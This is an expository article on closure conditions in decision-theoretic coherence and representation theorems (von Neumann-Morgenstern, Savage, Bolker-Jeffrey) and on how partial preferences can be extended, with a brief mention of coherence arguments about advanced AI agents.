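# Closure Conditions on Preferences and Decisions in Coherence Theorems

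## What do coherence theorems say, and what does "closed" mean in them?

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory that connect the structure of an agent's preferences with maximising expected utility. A typical theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent ranks its options as if it assigned numbers to outcomes and averaged them, weighted by probability. One such axiom is that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known coherence theorem in the 1940s. Economists use these theorems to model choice, philosophers use them in arguments about what rationality requires, and some writers on AI safety use them to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave.

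Many of the theorems assume some form of closure. A set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to members of the set always gives a member of the set. For example, the whole numbers are closed under addition but not under division, since 1 divided by 2 is not a whole number. In preference theory, "closed" can describe the things an agent compares, the preferences it holds, or the kinds of attitude available to it.

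### Preference, indifference and gaps

An option is anything an agent can compare with something else. Economists usually work with bundles of goods and philosophers with propositions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. An agent strictly prefers *a* to *b*, written *a* ≻ *b*, when it ranks *a* above *b*. It is indifferent between them, written *a* ∼ *b*, when it ranks them equally. Theorists often start from weak preference, *a* ≽ *b*, which means that the agent considers *a* at least as good as *b*. The agent then strictly prefers *a* to *b* when *a* ≽ *b* holds but *b* ≽ *a* does not, and is indifferent when both hold. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between *a* and *b*.

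Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive when *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c* together imply *a* ≽ *c*. Strict preference is then transitive too. If *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*. If *c* ≽ *a* also held, then *b* ≽ *c* and *c* ≽ *a* would imply *b* ≽ *a*, which contradicts *a* ≻ *b*, so *a* ≻ *c*.

A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, since an agent in either condition may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes them by slightly improving one option. Suppose an agent has no strict preference between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills. If adding an eleventh bill to one pot makes the agent prefer it, the agent was indifferent before. Someone else may have no strict preference between receiving a Fabergé egg and recovering a long-lost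 wedding album, and may well still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If so, the person had a gap, because any improvement to either option would make an indifferent agent prefer it.

The test depends on a form of transitivity, which *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) sets out formally. Let *x*⁺ be a slightly better version of *x*. Suppose the agent strictly prefers neither *x* nor *y* to the other, and does not strictly prefer *x*⁺ to *y*. If it were indifferent between *x* and *y*, then *x*⁺ ≻ *x* and *x* ∼ *y* would yield *x*⁺ ≻ *y*, which contradicts the supposition. The step to *x*⁺ ≻ *y* uses that form of transitivity, and the argument is valid exactly when it holds among the three options. Without it, an agent could prefer *x*⁺ to *x* but be indifferent between *y* and each of them, and these preferences would be complete and contain no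 cycle.

*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* objects that someone who starts from completeness can run the argument in reverse and conclude that transitivity fails. The argument therefore supports gaps only for those who already have independent reason to favour transitivity over completeness. This objection is right about what the argument can prove, but it does not change the definition of a gap, which is the absence of both preference and indifference, whether or not any test detects it.

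A utility function *u* assigns a number to each option. It represents a set of preferences when *a* ≻ *b* holds if and only if *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*), and the agent is indifferent between *a* and *b* if and only if the numbers are equal. Only complete and transitive preferences can be represented this way, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and "larger than" and "equal to" are transitive. If an agent's preferences have gaps, there may still be a utility function for which *a* ≻ *b* guarantees *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*), but a larger number does not guarantee a preference.

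### Representation theorems and coherence arguments

A representation theorem, as Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, defines it, has an "if and only if" form: behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective rationalises it. The objective may be a utility function, a probability measure or both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with given probabilities. Write *pX* + (1−*p*)*Z* for the lottery that yields *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

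- Completeness: for all lotteries *X* and *Y*, *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X*.
- Transitivity: if *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*.
- Independence: if *X* ≻ *Y*, then *pX* + (1−*p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1−*p*)*Z*, for every *Z* and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, then there are *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 such that *pX* + (1−*p*)*Z* ≻ *Y* and *Y* ≻ *qX* + (1−*q*)*Z*.

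An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

A coherence argument, unlike either theorem, concerns what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom, and it needs premises that a representation theorem lacks. Thornley reconstructs the version current in AI safety. The first premise is that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser would. (A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) The second premise is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion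 is that these agents will behave as expected-utility maximisers.

Thornley reviewed the results cited for the opening premise and found none that establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem links undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

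Philosophers use money pumps to argue that agents should satisfy the axioms. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it began with. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence. He concludes that rationality requires the axioms, whereas the AI safety argument is a prediction that advanced agents will satisfy them. Thornley objects that both claims depend on doubtful assumptions about how an agent chooses over a sequence of trades. The representation theorems hold either way, because they don't rely on premises about conduct and loss.

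Andrews points out that classical axiomatisations such as Savage's assume preferences in every conceivable comparison, while anyone who studies a real agent has only finitely many of its choices to work with. Some axioms, including continuity, place no constraint on preferences over a finite set of options.

### Three kinds of closure

Domain closure requires the set of options over which an agent has preferences to contain everything that one can build from its members by certain operations. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, the operation is probability mixing, so any mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery to which the axioms apply. When the options are propositions, the operations are negation, conjunction and disjunction. Some principles make sense only on a closed domain. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the principle that if *p* ≽ *q*, then "*p* or *q*"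 lies between them in the preference ordering, which applies only if the disjunction is also an option.

Attitude closure is a condition on the agent: it holds every preference or decision that the ones it already holds entail. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, give an exact definition. They call the set of all attitudes that an agent holds its constitution, and they identify a theory of rationality *T* with the set of constitutions that count as rational. A constitution *C* entails an attitude when every rational constitution that includes *C* contains that attitude. In symbols, the consequences of *C* are

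Cn(*C*) = ⋂ {*C*′ ∈ *T* : *C* ⊆ *C*′},

and *C* is closed when *C* = Cn(*C*). The definition covers more than preference. If rationality requires people to intend whatever they believe they are obliged to do, then a closed constitution with the belief also contains the intention. It also makes entailment relative to a theory of rationality, so two people who disagree about the axioms may disagree about whether an agent's attitudes are closed.

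The premise behind the small-improvement test is a closure condition in this sense. An agent might prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone and be indifferent between the egg and the album, but never have formed the preference that follows, for the egg with a dollar over the album. The test would then wrongly indicate a gap between the egg and the album, when the gap is between the egg with a dollar and the album. Van Hees and colleagues prove that a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough for the test to show that there is a gap somewhere among the three options, but not where it is. Suzumura consistency forbids a chain of weak preferences from *x* to *y* when the agent strictly prefers *y* to *x*.

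Closure of attitude types concerns which attitudes exist for an agent to hold. A type of attitude is closed when, for any attitudes of that type, there are also attitudes of that type that serve as their negation, conjunction and disjunction. Belief is closed because, besides the beliefs that it is raining and that it is cold, there are beliefs that it is not raining, that it is raining and cold, and that it is raining or cold. Preference is not closed, since no single preference between two options amounts to "preferring *a* to *b* or preferring *c* to *d*".

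Decisions raise the same difficulty. In *Reply to Commentators*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (2022) explains normative judgments, such as the judgment that one must pack, through the states of permitting, forbidding and requiring oneself to do something. Forbidding oneself to leave conflicts with permitting oneself to leave, much as a statement conflicts with its negation. But people also make disjunctive judgments, and none of these states is by itself the disjunction of forbidding oneself to leave and requiring oneself to pack.

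The three conditions are independent. Suppose an agent's options are all the lotteries over a car, a bicycle and a watch. It prefers the car to the bicycle but has no preference between a coin toss for the car or the watch and a coin toss for the bicycle or the watch, although the independence axiom entails one. The domain is closed under mixing, but the attitudes are not closed. Now suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, salad to bread and soup to bread. These preferences include everything that transitivity entails, but the domain is not closed under mixing because the menu contains no lotteries. Neither agent's attitude types are closed, because neither has disjunctive preferences available.

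A type of attitude can be closed even when a person's attitudes of that type are not, as when someone believes *p* and believes "if *p* then *q*" but fails to believe *q*. A type of attitude can also be closed when its domain is not. The diner's three dishes have six strict rankings. Suppose each attitude rules out some of the six and leaves the rest open. An attitude's negation leaves open exactly the rankings that the attitude rules out. The conjunction of two attitudes leaves open the rankings that both leave open, and their disjunction leaves open those that at least one does. All these attitudes exist although the menu still has only three items.

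### Why completeness is not a closure condition

Completeness and attitude closure both count against an agent that lacks certain preferences, which makes them easy to run together. Dietrich and colleagues separate them by logical form. A closedness condition requires that an agent with all the attitudes in some set *P* also has a particular attitude *c*. For transitivity of strict preference, *P* contains *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c*, and the required attitude is *a* ≻ *c*. A completeness condition forbids having none of the attitudes in some set. For preference the set is {*a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *a*, *a* ∼ *b*}, and the condition applies whatever else the agent thinks. (Consistency conditions, such as the ban on preference cycles, forbid having all the attitudes in a set.)

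An agent with no preferences satisfies transitivity, because it has none from which others could follow, but it fails completeness on every pair. Similarly, if two people have different complete rankings, the strict preferences they share are closed under transitivity but usually incomplete. Closing a set of attitudes means adding only what follows from them, so there is just one smallest result. Completing a set often requires a choice, because the gap between egg and album could become a preference either way or indifference, and the person's other attitudes may favour none of the three.

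For this reason, one can accept attitude closure as a requirement of rationality and reject completeness. Dietrich and colleagues allow this position because the completeness requirement in their framework may be empty, which leaves only consistency and closedness in the theory of rationality.

### A small example

An agent prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, but has no view on how *a* compares with *c*. Its preferences are consistent, because adding *a* ≻ *c* would complete the ranking without violating any axiom or removing an existing preference. They are not closed, because transitivity entails *a* ≻ *c* and the agent lacks that preference. They are also incomplete, because the agent neither prefers one of *a* and *c* to the other nor is indifferent between them.

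Now set *u*(*a*) = 3, *u*(*b*) = 2 and *u*(*c*) = 1. These utilities fit both of the agent's preferences, but they also place *a* above *c*. Every other utility function that fits the two preferences does the same, because it must satisfy *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*) > *u*(*c*). The comparisons shared by all these functions therefore give three preferences, while the agent has only two. The three together are the transitive closure of the agent's preferences, which adds a direct link wherever a chain of preferences leads from one option to another. Economists routinely take this step. In the method that Andrews describes, a consumer who buys *x* when *y* is affordable, and *y* when *z* is affordable, counts as having revealed a preference for *x* over *z*. The economist infers that preference, and the consumer may never have compared *x* with *z*.

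The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a gap like the one between *a* and *c* uniquely resolvable incompleteness, because transitivity allows only one way to fill it in. Without the preference for *b* over *c*, the agent prefers *a* to *b* but has no view on *c*, which could rank above both, below both, between them or level with either. The agent's preferences are then closed under transitivity but still incomplete. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for *a*, *b* and *c* fit them, and so do 2, 1 and 3, which put *c* first.

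Lotteries introduce domain closure. If *a*, *b* and *c* have utilities 3, 2 and 1, an even chance of *a* or *c* has expected utility ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as *b*. Utilities of 30, 2 and 1 fit the original two preferences equally well, but give the lottery an expected utility of 15.5, more than *b*. The preferences of an agent that compares only *a*, *b* and *c* can't decide between these assignments. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could fix the utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit, because their agent also ranks the lotteries.

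An agent with three options and two preferences therefore fails to meet their theorem's assumptions in several ways. Which kinds of closure does each theorem need? And which of these must an agent satisfy, so that this one would be irrational, or worse off by its own standards, if it left its preferences as they are?

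## Which theorems assume that the set of options is closed?

All the classic representation theorems assume that the set of options is closed. The agent ranks lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, acts in Savage's, and propositions in Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's. In each theorem, certain operations make new items out of old ones, and the agent must rank the new items too. The theorems differ in the operations they use and in how tightly they fix the agent's utilities and probabilities.

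### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: mixing lotteries

The theorem starts with a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries over them that is closed under mixing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes, it also assumes that compound lotteries, whose prizes are themselves lotteries, reduce to simple ones. For example, an even chance of getting a ticket with an even chance of winning counts as a one-in-four chance of winning. Even with only two outcomes, the set of lotteries is infinite, because it includes a lottery between them for every probability from 0 to 1.

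The independence and continuity axioms are about mixtures, so without mixtures they would have nothing to apply to. The proof also uses mixtures to measure utility. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff that makes the agent indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Continuity and the other axioms guarantee that such a chance exists. If it is ¾, Bangkok has a utility of ¾.

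Other lotteries get their utilities by substitution. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. The agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a ¾ chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam), so by independence, replacing Bangkok with that chance doesn't change the lottery's rank. The new lottery gives Cardiff with probability ½ × ¾ + ½ × 1 = ⅞ and Amsterdam otherwise, and ⅞ is also the expected utility of the original lottery. The general proof uses the same method to turn every lottery into a mixture of the best and worst outcomes, then ranks the lotteries by the probability of the best one. Each step relies on the agent's preferences about lotteries it may never have been offered.

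This gives a utility function that is unique up to a positive linear transformation. If *u* represents the agent's preferences over lotteries by expected utility, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. For example, 4*u* + 1 gives the three cities utilities of 1, 4 and 5, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

### Savage: splicing acts

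Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, while Savage derives them from preferences. His agent does not know which state of the world is actual. It ranks acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to every state. An event is a set of states.

Savage's theorem requires both events and acts to be closed under certain operations. Events form a Boolean algebra, so the complement of any event is an event, as are the union and intersection of any two events. Acts are closed under splicing, meaning that for any acts *f* and *g* and any event *E*, there is an act that has the outcomes of *f* if *E* occurs and the outcomes of *g* if it does not. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, call this operation "cut-and-paste" and observe that Savage assumes this closure without stating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents the theory with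 every function from states to outcomes counted as an act, which guarantees closure under splicing.

Savage's own illustration concerns a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
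| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Splicing "break it into the bowl" and "throw it away" along the event that the egg is good produces a new act, which yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with no washing-up in either case. Only a cook who already knew whether the egg was good could perform this act, but Savage's agent has to rank it along with the other three.

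The derivation of probability depends on such acts. Suppose the agent prefers prize *x* to prize *y*. One act yields *x* if *E* occurs and *y* otherwise, and another yields *x* if *F* occurs and *y* otherwise. Both acts are splices of the constant acts "*x* in every state" and "*y* in every state". Savage defines the agent as considering *E* at least as probable as *F* when it ranks the *E* act at least as high as the *F* act. His axiom P4 requires that this comparison not depend on the choice of prizes.

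Savage's sure-thing principle, his counterpart to the independence axiom, also assumes that the domain includes acts that combine parts of other acts. If *f* and *g* have the same outcomes outside an event *E*, then replacing those shared outcomes with the same new ones in both acts must not change the agent's preference between them. This constrains the agent only if the altered acts are in the domain.

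Savage has to divide events finely to turn comparisons into numbers. His axiom P6 says that if the agent prefers *g* to *f*, then for any outcome there is a finite partition of the states so fine that changing either act to give that outcome throughout any one cell leaves the preference unchanged. The cells could be, for example, the possible results of a long series of coin tosses. Together with his other axioms, P6 requires infinitely many states.

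Savage also assumed that events are closed under countably infinite unions, which makes them a σ-algebra. He used this to split an event into two equally probable parts. His construction builds the parts in stages, with a remainder that shrinks by at least half each time. The remainder never disappears after finitely many stages, so he took the union of the pieces from infinitely many stages. Savage found the assumption peculiar because he did not require probabilities to add up over infinite unions. Gaifman and Liu prove that his theorem on probability still holds when events are closed only under finite operations. An event may then have no part with exactly a third of its probability, for example, but it has parts that come as close to a third as one likes.

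As Gaifman and Liu (2015) explain in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Savage's derivation of probabilities needs only two constant acts that the agent does not rank equally, but his derivation of utilities assumes a constant act for every outcome. With all these acts in the domain, the theorem gives a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

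### Sixty-four acts

Even a few states and outcomes produce many acts. Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, rainy or snowy, and the outcomes are a swim in the sunshine, a walk in the rain, sledging in fresh snow, and a day indoors with a book. An act assigns one of the four outcomes to each of the three states, so there are 4³ = 64 acts. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between the acts in each of the 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 pairs.

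Most of these acts are impossible, because a swim in the sunshine requires sun, and the walk and the sledging likewise need their own weather. Each state therefore allows only two of the four outcomes, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible acts and 28 pairs of them. The other 1,988 comparisons involve at least one impossible act, such as "swim in the sunshine if it snows". Of the four constant acts, only staying in with a book is possible.

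Three states are also far too few for Savage's theorem. Splitting each kind of weather by the result of a coin toss gives six states, 4,096 acts and 8,386,560 pairs of acts, but P6 requires that the states can be split further without end.

### The objection to impossible acts

The economist Peter Fishburn pointed out in 1970 that the outcomes possible in one state may differ greatly from those possible in another. Robert Aumann raised the matter in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Jacques Drèze published in 1987 with his own essay on state-dependent preferences. John Broome later gave the name "Rectangular Field Assumption" to the requirement that the agent rank every function from states to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is hard to see how an agent could form preferences over nonsensical acts, or why rationality should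 require it to.

Gaifman and Liu say of the omelette example that a cook can imagine a miracle that makes a good six-egg omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one. The further difficulty is that the theory requires the cook to rank that miracle at a definite place among the real possibilities.

Savage responded to the dependence of value on states by describing outcomes more fully. In another of his examples, someone going on a picnic must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Owning a racket is not a suitable outcome, because its value depends on whether the picnic is near a tennis court or near water. Savage instead proposed outcomes such as "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim. These descriptions make it plausible that an outcome is equally good in every state where it occurs, which his axiom P3 requires.

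More detailed outcomes also make the problem of impossible acts worse. "Owning a racket" could be an outcome in every state, but a constant act for the swim has to provide the swim even in the state where there is no water nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this an internal tension in Savage's framework, since more detailed outcomes make P3 more plausible and the Rectangular Field Assumption less so. The tension is serious because Savage cannot ease either problem by changing how detailed the outcomes are without making the other worse.

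Replacing outcomes with sums of money would avoid the impossible acts, because a person can receive fifty dollars in any weather. Gaifman and Liu reject this because they think the appeal of Savage's system is that it can evaluate things other than money and goods. The philosopher James Dreier has argued that impossible acts matter less than the critics suppose.

Gaifman and Liu's own remedy is to keep only two constant acts, a better one with utility 1 and a worse one with utility 0. For any act *f* ranked between these two, they find an event *E* such that the agent is indifferent between *f* and the act that yields the better constant if *E* occurs and the worse one otherwise. The utility of *f* is then the probability of *E*. The method covers acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which they consider enough for any decision a person actually faces.

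This removes the miracles, because splicing only assigns to each state an outcome that some existing act would produce there. But splicing still creates the act that only a cook who knows the egg's condition could perform. The remedy therefore weakens the closure assumption considerably, but the assumption still requires options that the agent could not choose.

### Jeffrey and Bolker: negation and disjunction

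Jeffrey's theory removes the separation between states, acts and outcomes. The agent ranks propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, so if *A* and *B* belong to it, then so do "not-*A*" and "*A* or *B*", and therefore "*A* and *B*".

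The agent ranks everything in the algebra except the contradiction, which is true in no world. The ranked domain is therefore not quite closed, because the tautology, which is true in every world, is ranked but its negation is not.

Bolker's theorem also assumes that the algebra is complete and atomless. Completeness here means that every set of mutually incompatible propositions, even an infinite one, has a disjunction in the algebra. It is unrelated to completeness of preferences. Atomlessness means that every proposition other than the contradiction divides into more specific ones. For example, "I swim with friends" divides according to whether I get cramp, and "I swim with friends and get cramp" divides according to whether I drown. Because this division never ends, no proposition is a final outcome whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs about how it might come true.

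The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy an averaging condition. For incompatible propositions *A* and *B*,

- if *A* ≻ *B*, then *A* ≻ (*A* or *B*) ≻ *B*;
- if *A* ∼ *B*, then *A* ∼ (*A* or *B*) ∼ *B*.

The condition resembles independence but is much weaker. Independence covers mixtures of two lotteries in any proportions, whereas the agent's beliefs fix the proportions in a disjunction.

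The last axiom, impartiality, uses disjunctions to compare probabilities. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, *A* and *B*, and ranks a third proposition *C*, incompatible with both, above them. If *A* is more probable than *B*, then "*A* or *C*" is worse than "*B* or *C*", because *A* lowers the average more. The agent is indifferent between the two disjunctions exactly when *A* and *B* are equally probable. Impartiality requires this test of equal probability to give the same result for every suitable *C*, whether the agent ranks it above *A* and *B* or below them. Broome admits that this explanation assumes expected utility, which the axiom is supposed to help derive, and adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect.

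Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, describes what impartiality contributes. Averaging and continuity alone give a representation that is too general for decision theory. Impartiality reduces it to a probability function *P* and a value function *V* such that, for incompatible *A* and *B*,

*V*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*V*(*B*)] ÷ [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

The value of a disjunction is the average of its disjuncts' values, weighted by each disjunct's probability given that the disjunction is true.

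Closure under negation ties the value of every proposition to the value of its negation. If the tautology has value 0, then *P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(not-*A*)*V*(not-*A*) = 0, because "*A* or not-*A*" is the tautology. Suppose *A* has probability 0.2 and value 10. Then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × *V*(not-*A*) = 0, so *V*(not-*A*) = −2.5. If *A* had probability 0.5 instead, *V*(not-*A*) would be −10. In both cases not-*A* ranks below the tautology, and the probability and value of *A* determine how far below, even if the agent has never thought of not-*A* as something to rank.

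### What Jeffrey avoids, and what it costs

Savage's gambles attach outcomes to states that may be unable to cause them. A gamble can make fine weather tomorrow depend on whether a coin lands heads, although, as Broome remarks, tossing a coin cannot determine the weather. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have the same problem when their prizes are not things someone could hand over. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent combines "it is fine tomorrow" with "it rains tomorrow" by disjunction, and the disjuncts keep the probabilities the agent already gives them, so the agent need not imagine a world with different causal laws. Jeffrey regarded this as his theory's main advantage.

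The price is a looser result. In Savage's theorem the probabilities are unique, but in Bolker's they usually are not. With the value of the tautology fixed at 0, the same preferences also fit the functions

*P*′(*A*) = *P*(*A*)(1 + *cV*(*A*)) and *V*′(*A*) = *aV*(*A*) ÷ (1 + *cV*(*A*)),

where *a* is positive and *c* is any number that keeps 1 + *cV* positive for every proposition in the domain.

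In the example above, let *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.15. The probability of *A* becomes 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 and its value becomes 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4, while not-*A* gets a probability of 0.5 and a value of −4. The new functions rank all propositions in the domain exactly as the old ones did, provided that every original value was comfortably above −6.67. An observer who knew the agent's entire ranking could not tell whether the agent considered *A* unlikely and very good, or as likely as not and moderately good. The ranking determines the probabilities only when values are unbounded both above and below, and values are then unique up to a choice of unit once the tautology has value 0.

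Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey attribute the difference to the larger set of preferences in the other theories. If an agent ranks gambles with arbitrary probabilities, its comparisons separate a change in belief from a change in desire, but Jeffrey's agent does not rank those gambles. The impossible options in Savage's domain therefore help to supply the uniqueness for which people value his theorem. Gaifman and Liu's version assumes less, as does Richard Bradley's, which drops the Rectangular Field Assumption by giving the set of prospects extra structure.

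Keeping the agent's actual probabilities has another consequence, which critics consider a fault. Broome describes twins who think alike and must each choose whether to act nicely or nastily towards the other. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets 0. Suppose the twins make the same choice with probability 0.9. Jeffrey's theory then values acting nicely at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 and acting nastily at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But neither twin's choice influences the other's, and each gets more by acting nastily, whatever the other does. Broome concludes that the theory may be a poor account of what to choose but still a good account of which propositions it would be better to have true.

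### From a closed domain to required preferences

Completeness requires little of an agent when the menu is short but a great deal when the domain is closed, because the agent must then have a preference or be indifferent between any two options that mixing, splicing or disjunction can produce. Closure by itself requires nothing of the agent.

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, calls both assumptions "structure axioms" and contrasts them with coherence axioms such as transitivity. Preferences that maximise expected utility must be transitive, but they need not cover an infinite domain. The structure axioms are needed for the proof, and an agent with only a few preferences might satisfy every coherence axiom. But the domain is infinite in all three theorems, so each concerns an agent with infinitely many preferences. Wedgwood doubts that a human could have so many,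 because the mind is finite and representing each pair of prospects uses some part of it.

Theorems for partial rankings do not assume completeness, so their representation is less definite. Peter Hammond's argument for expected utility assumes a rich domain of decision trees instead of a rich set of options.

None of the three theorems assumes that preference is closed as a type of attitude, though completeness can make it look as if they do. If an agent's preferences are complete, then whenever it does not prefer *A* to *B*, it considers *B* at least as good as *A*, and this weak preference seems to serve as the negation of preferring *A* to *B*. Without completeness, an agent can have a gap between *A* and *B*, in which case it neither prefers *A* to *B* nor considers *B* at least as good as *A*.

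Disjunction shows this more clearly, because Jeffrey's agent ranks disjunctions. Suppose that *A* and *B* are incompatible and that the agent prefers "*A* or *B*" to *C*. By the averaging condition, at least one of the disjuncts is as good as the whole disjunction, so the agent prefers *A* to *C* or prefers *B* to *C*. This conclusion is true because the agent has at least one of those two preferences, and it does not describe a separate, disjunctive preference. The algebra contains disjunctions of the propositions that the agent ranks, but no axiom provides for disjunctions of the agent's preferences.

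## What remains of the theorems when an agent ranks only some options?

An agent that ranks only a few options fails the assumptions of all three classic theorems, but its preferences may still fit a utility function. They do if they are extendable, meaning that adding more preferences can produce a complete set that satisfies the axioms. Exact conditions for extendability exist for both simple rankings and expected utility, and they require neither a closed domain nor complete preferences. However, many utility functions usually fit such preferences, whereas the classic theorems give only one.

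### Extending a ranking

An extension has to keep the agent's strict preferences as well as its weak ones. Otherwise, as Nishimura and Ok (2018) note in *Preference Structures*, a ranking on which all options are equally good would extend any set of preferences.

Edward Szpilrajn showed in 1930 that transitive preferences can always be extended to preferences that are both complete and transitive. The proof takes two options *x* and *y* that the agent has not ranked against each other. It places everything at least as good as *x*, including *x* itself, above everything that *y* is at least as good as, including *y* itself. The result is still transitive, and it reverses no existing preference, because a conflict could arise only if the agent already considered *y* at least as good as *x*. On a finite set, repeating this step eventually ranks every pair. On an infinite set, the proof needs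 the axiom of choice.

The result requires less than transitivity. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976 that preferences have a complete and transitive extension if and only if they contain no cycle with a strict preference. Van Hees and colleagues used this condition, called Suzumura consistency, in their analysis of small improvements. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) prove both directions in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*. If there is a cycle with a strict preference, any extension contains the same cycle and so can't be transitive. If there is none, adding every preference that transitivity entails gives transitive preferences without cancelling any strict one, and Szpilrajn's theorem then guarantees a complete and transitive extension.

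Weaker conditions, such as having acyclic or transitive strict preferences, do not guarantee that an agent's preferences have a transitive extension. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b* but is indifferent between *b* and *c* and between *c* and *a*. Its strict preferences contain no cycle and are trivially transitive. But a transitive extension would have to rank *a* and *b* equally, because the agent is indifferent between each of them and *c*, and this contradicts its preference for *a* over *b*.

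The theorem needs neither domain closure, since the set of options can be anything, nor attitude closure. The earlier agent preferred *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* but had no view on *a* and *c*, and exactly one complete ranking extends its preferences. If the agent only prefers *a* to *b*, five complete rankings extend its preferences, one for each place *c* could take, and the only comparison they share is that *a* is above *b*. In general, reflexive and transitive preferences consist of exactly the comparisons shared by all their complete and transitive extensions.

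### Closing the family of menus

When an economist knows an agent only through its choices, the family of menus from which the agent has chosen may also be closed or not. The family is closed under union if combining the options on any of its menus gives a menu in the family. It is closed under intersection if the options that any of its menus have in common, provided there are any, also form a menu in the family.

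Suppose an agent chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*}, *y* from {*y*, *z*} and *z* from {*x*, *z*}. No ranking explains these choices, but they satisfy Kenneth Arrow's choice axiom. The axiom requires that if we remove options from a menu but leave some that the agent chose, the agent chooses exactly those from the smaller menu. It doesn't constrain the choices here, because none of the three menus contains another.

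Closing the family under union adds {*x*, *y*, *z*}, and the agent can no longer satisfy the axiom. If it chooses *x* from all three options, it should also choose *x* from {*x*, *z*}, but it chose *z*. Choosing *y* or *z* conflicts in the same way with its choice from another pair. Closing the family under intersection adds only menus with a single option, which create no conflict.

The example fits the general results in Bossert and Suzumura's *Domain Closedness Conditions and Rational Choice* (2005). Arrow's axiom guarantees that a complete and transitive ranking explains the choices if the family of menus is closed under union, but not if it is closed only under intersection. Bossert and Suzumura also compare forty definitions of what it is for preferences to explain choices, which differ, for example, in whether the preferences must be complete and how coherent they must be. Closure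 under intersection does not change the logical relations among these definitions. Closure under arbitrary unions adds one implication: if complete preferences whose strict part is transitive explain the choices, then so do complete and reflexive preferences without strict cycles.

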